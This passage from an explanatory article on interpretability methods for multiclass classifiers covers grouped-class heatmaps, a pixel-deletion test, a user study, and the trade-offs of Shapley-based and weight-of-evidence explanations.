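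The groups reflect which classes the network confuses, so they can differ from a human classification. "Screwdriver" and "syringe" are close together because they look alike to the network. "Computer mouse" and "keyboard" form a group because they often appear in the same photograph.

To explain a group of classes $C$, the method assigns it the combined logit $\ln \sum_{k \in C} e^{z_k}$ and subtracts the rival groups' heatmap from the heatmap for $C$. If the attribution method is linear in the output, the result explains the log-odds of $C$ against the rival groups. In the toy model, the Shapley values of fur and pointed ears are 3 and 1.62, respectively, for "cat or dog" over "truck", and 0 and 1 for "cat" over "dog".

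The method then sets all negative values to zero, so a blank region may be neutral or count against the class. With two classes in a group, the evidence against one appears on the other's map. With three or more, readers can't always tell which other class a region supports.

#### Deleting pixels and matching heatmaps

Xie and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. For each class in a group, they deleted the highest-scored pixels and multiplied the class's probability by 1 minus the probability of its rivals in the group. This product should fall quickly if the heatmap marks the evidence that separates the classes. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, using Grad-CAM or RISE, a method that hides random parts of the image and records the effect. A smaller area under the curve and a larger drop are better.

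| Heatmaps | Area, Grad-CAM (thousandths) | Area, RISE (thousandths) | Drop, Grad-CAM (hundredths) | Drop, RISE (hundredths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each class separately | 7.54 | 5.18 | 6.84 | 8.19 |
| One stage, by subtraction | 7.19 | 4.65 | 7.01 | 8.35 |
| One stage, by multiplication | 7.68 | 4.96 | 5.22 | 7.01 |
| Two stages | 5.78 | 4.08 | 8.21 | 8.97 |

The two-stage method did best throughout, and the result was the same with GoogLeNet. But the score measures contrasts within the groups, the same contrasts that the second stage explains. The one-stage methods instead contrast each class with all the leading classes.

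A user study involved 60 postgraduate students in a machine learning course and 60 first-year undergraduates with no deep learning experience. Each participant saw a photograph, two heatmaps and two labels that the network had found hard to separate, and had to match each label to its heatmap. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Participants | Each class separately | One stage, by multiplication | Two stages |
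|---|---|---|---|
| Postgraduates | 45% | 57% | 83% |
| Undergraduates | 40% | 51% | 75% |

The separate heatmaps didn't help participants tell the classes apart. The study doesn't show how much the grouping contributed, because it left out the better one-stage method, which subtracts heatmaps. For images with a single group, that method is identical to the two-stage one. Participants could also use their own knowledge, for example to match a heatmap that highlighted a red cross to "ambulance" rather than "police van". The test therefore measures whether people can tell heatmaps apart, and the deletion test is better evidence that the heatmaps describe the network.

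### What each method keeps and what it costs to read

The four methods keep different parts of the explanation. In the table, $K$ is the number of classes.

| Method | Sign | What adds up | Amount to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley compositions | For or against a class, relative to the average class | Contributions to the whole distribution | $K$ numbers per feature |
| Categorical Shapley values | Direction of each flip | Only the net gain or loss of each class | $K(K-1)$ numbers per feature |
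| Stepwise weight of evidence | For or against a group at each step | Log-odds at each step | About $\log_2 K$ numbers per feature if each step halves the classes |
| Two-stage heatmaps | Only evidence in favour | Nothing, once negative values are gone | One map per leading class and one per group |

With three classes, Shapley compositions are the easiest to justify, since a single plot shows every contribution without losing information. With 1,000 classes, they give each feature 1,000 numbers, and categorical Shapley values give it 999,000. The stepwise and two-stage methods stay readable because they omit most comparisons. For example, a step that compares all viral diseases with all bacterial ones doesn't explain why the model ranked "flu" above one particular bacterial disease.

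The methods also require different kinds of knowledge. Readers of Shapley compositions must think in ratios of probabilities, and readers of categorical values must remember that a flip refers to an imagined random draw. Noé and colleagues did not test their method on users. Neither did Franceschi and colleagues, who advise against offering theirs to the general public as a finished tool. Participants who used the weight of evidence needed a long tutorial and still struggled with prior probabilities. First-year students could use the two-stage heatmaps after a training phase, but matching two pictures with two labels is much easier than explaining why a model ruled out four news categories.

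Grouping classes shortens the explanation but gives more influence to the person or procedure that forms the groups. In the "cat or truck" example, an unhelpful group was enough to make fur count against the side that included "cat". Readers therefore need to see the groups along with the scores. For an important decision, they may also want a direct comparison between the two classes that concern them.
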